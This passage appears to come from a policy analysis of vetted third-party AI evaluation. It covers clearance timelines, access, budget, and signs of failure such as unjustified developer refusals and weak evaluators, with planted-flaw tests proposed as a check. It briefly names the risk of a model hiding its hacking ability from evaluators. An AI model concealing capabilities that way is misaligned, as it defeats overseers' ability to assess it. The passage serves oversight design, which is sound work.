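The background checks should finish on day 15, three working days before anyone needs them. If they ran two weeks late, the team would lose seven of its 12 days for training probes. The developer should start the checks before the eight weeks begin if it can.

The nonprofit's 12 non-citizens could do any of these tasks unless export rules or the contract prevented it. Its director abroad and the foreign foundation that helps fund it would get no access, and the contract would bar staff from showing them unpublished material. The nonprofit would disclose the foundation's funding in its report.

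No one at the nonprofit would need a clearance. If the government wanted to know whether foreign spies already knew the model's hacking methods, the nonprofit could, with the developer's permission, give its results to cleared officials. The officials could compare the results with classified intelligence without telling the nonprofit anything.

The budget looks realistic. At AVERI's planned spending of about $464,000 per person per year, six people for eight weeks would cost about $428,000, which is within the estimate for AAL-1. The team would have AL3 access but could not offer AAL-3 assurance, since providing that assurance would take years and cover the whole company. The team could report that it found no sign of the model hiding its hacking ability, but not that the developer's safety practices were sound.

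### Signs that a scheme is failing

If the developer's logs show that the team never opened the model's activations, the team may have asked for more access than it needed, or the people who passed the checks may not know how to build probes. The developer should find out which before it cuts that access for the next team.

Refused requests are harder to interpret. A developer that rejects eight requests out of ten may be hiding something, or the evaluators may be asking for too much. Even if there are no refusals, the reason may be that evaluators have stopped asking rather than that the developer is generous. A record of each request and the reason for any refusal would help distinguish these cases. If a company refuses without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors can.

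The most serious failure would be to choose evaluators for their clearances rather than their skill. This would be hard to spot from the reports, since a weak team that finds nothing can produce the same report as a strong team testing a safe model. One test is to give teams a model with a deliberately planted flaw. If uncleared specialists found it in nine trials out of ten and the cleared team in three, the clearance requirement would be making the evaluations worse.

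Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, so an oversight body should also have a second team repeat some real evaluations with the same access. Brundage and colleagues suggest such repeats to inspect evaluators' work. They also want public reports, at least quarterly, on the number of evaluators and the quality of their work.

A record of security incidents would show whether the vetting addresses the right problem. If a scheme spends most of its money on character checks while most of its incidents start with exposed keys or badly configured servers, it should move some of that money into security training and better systems.
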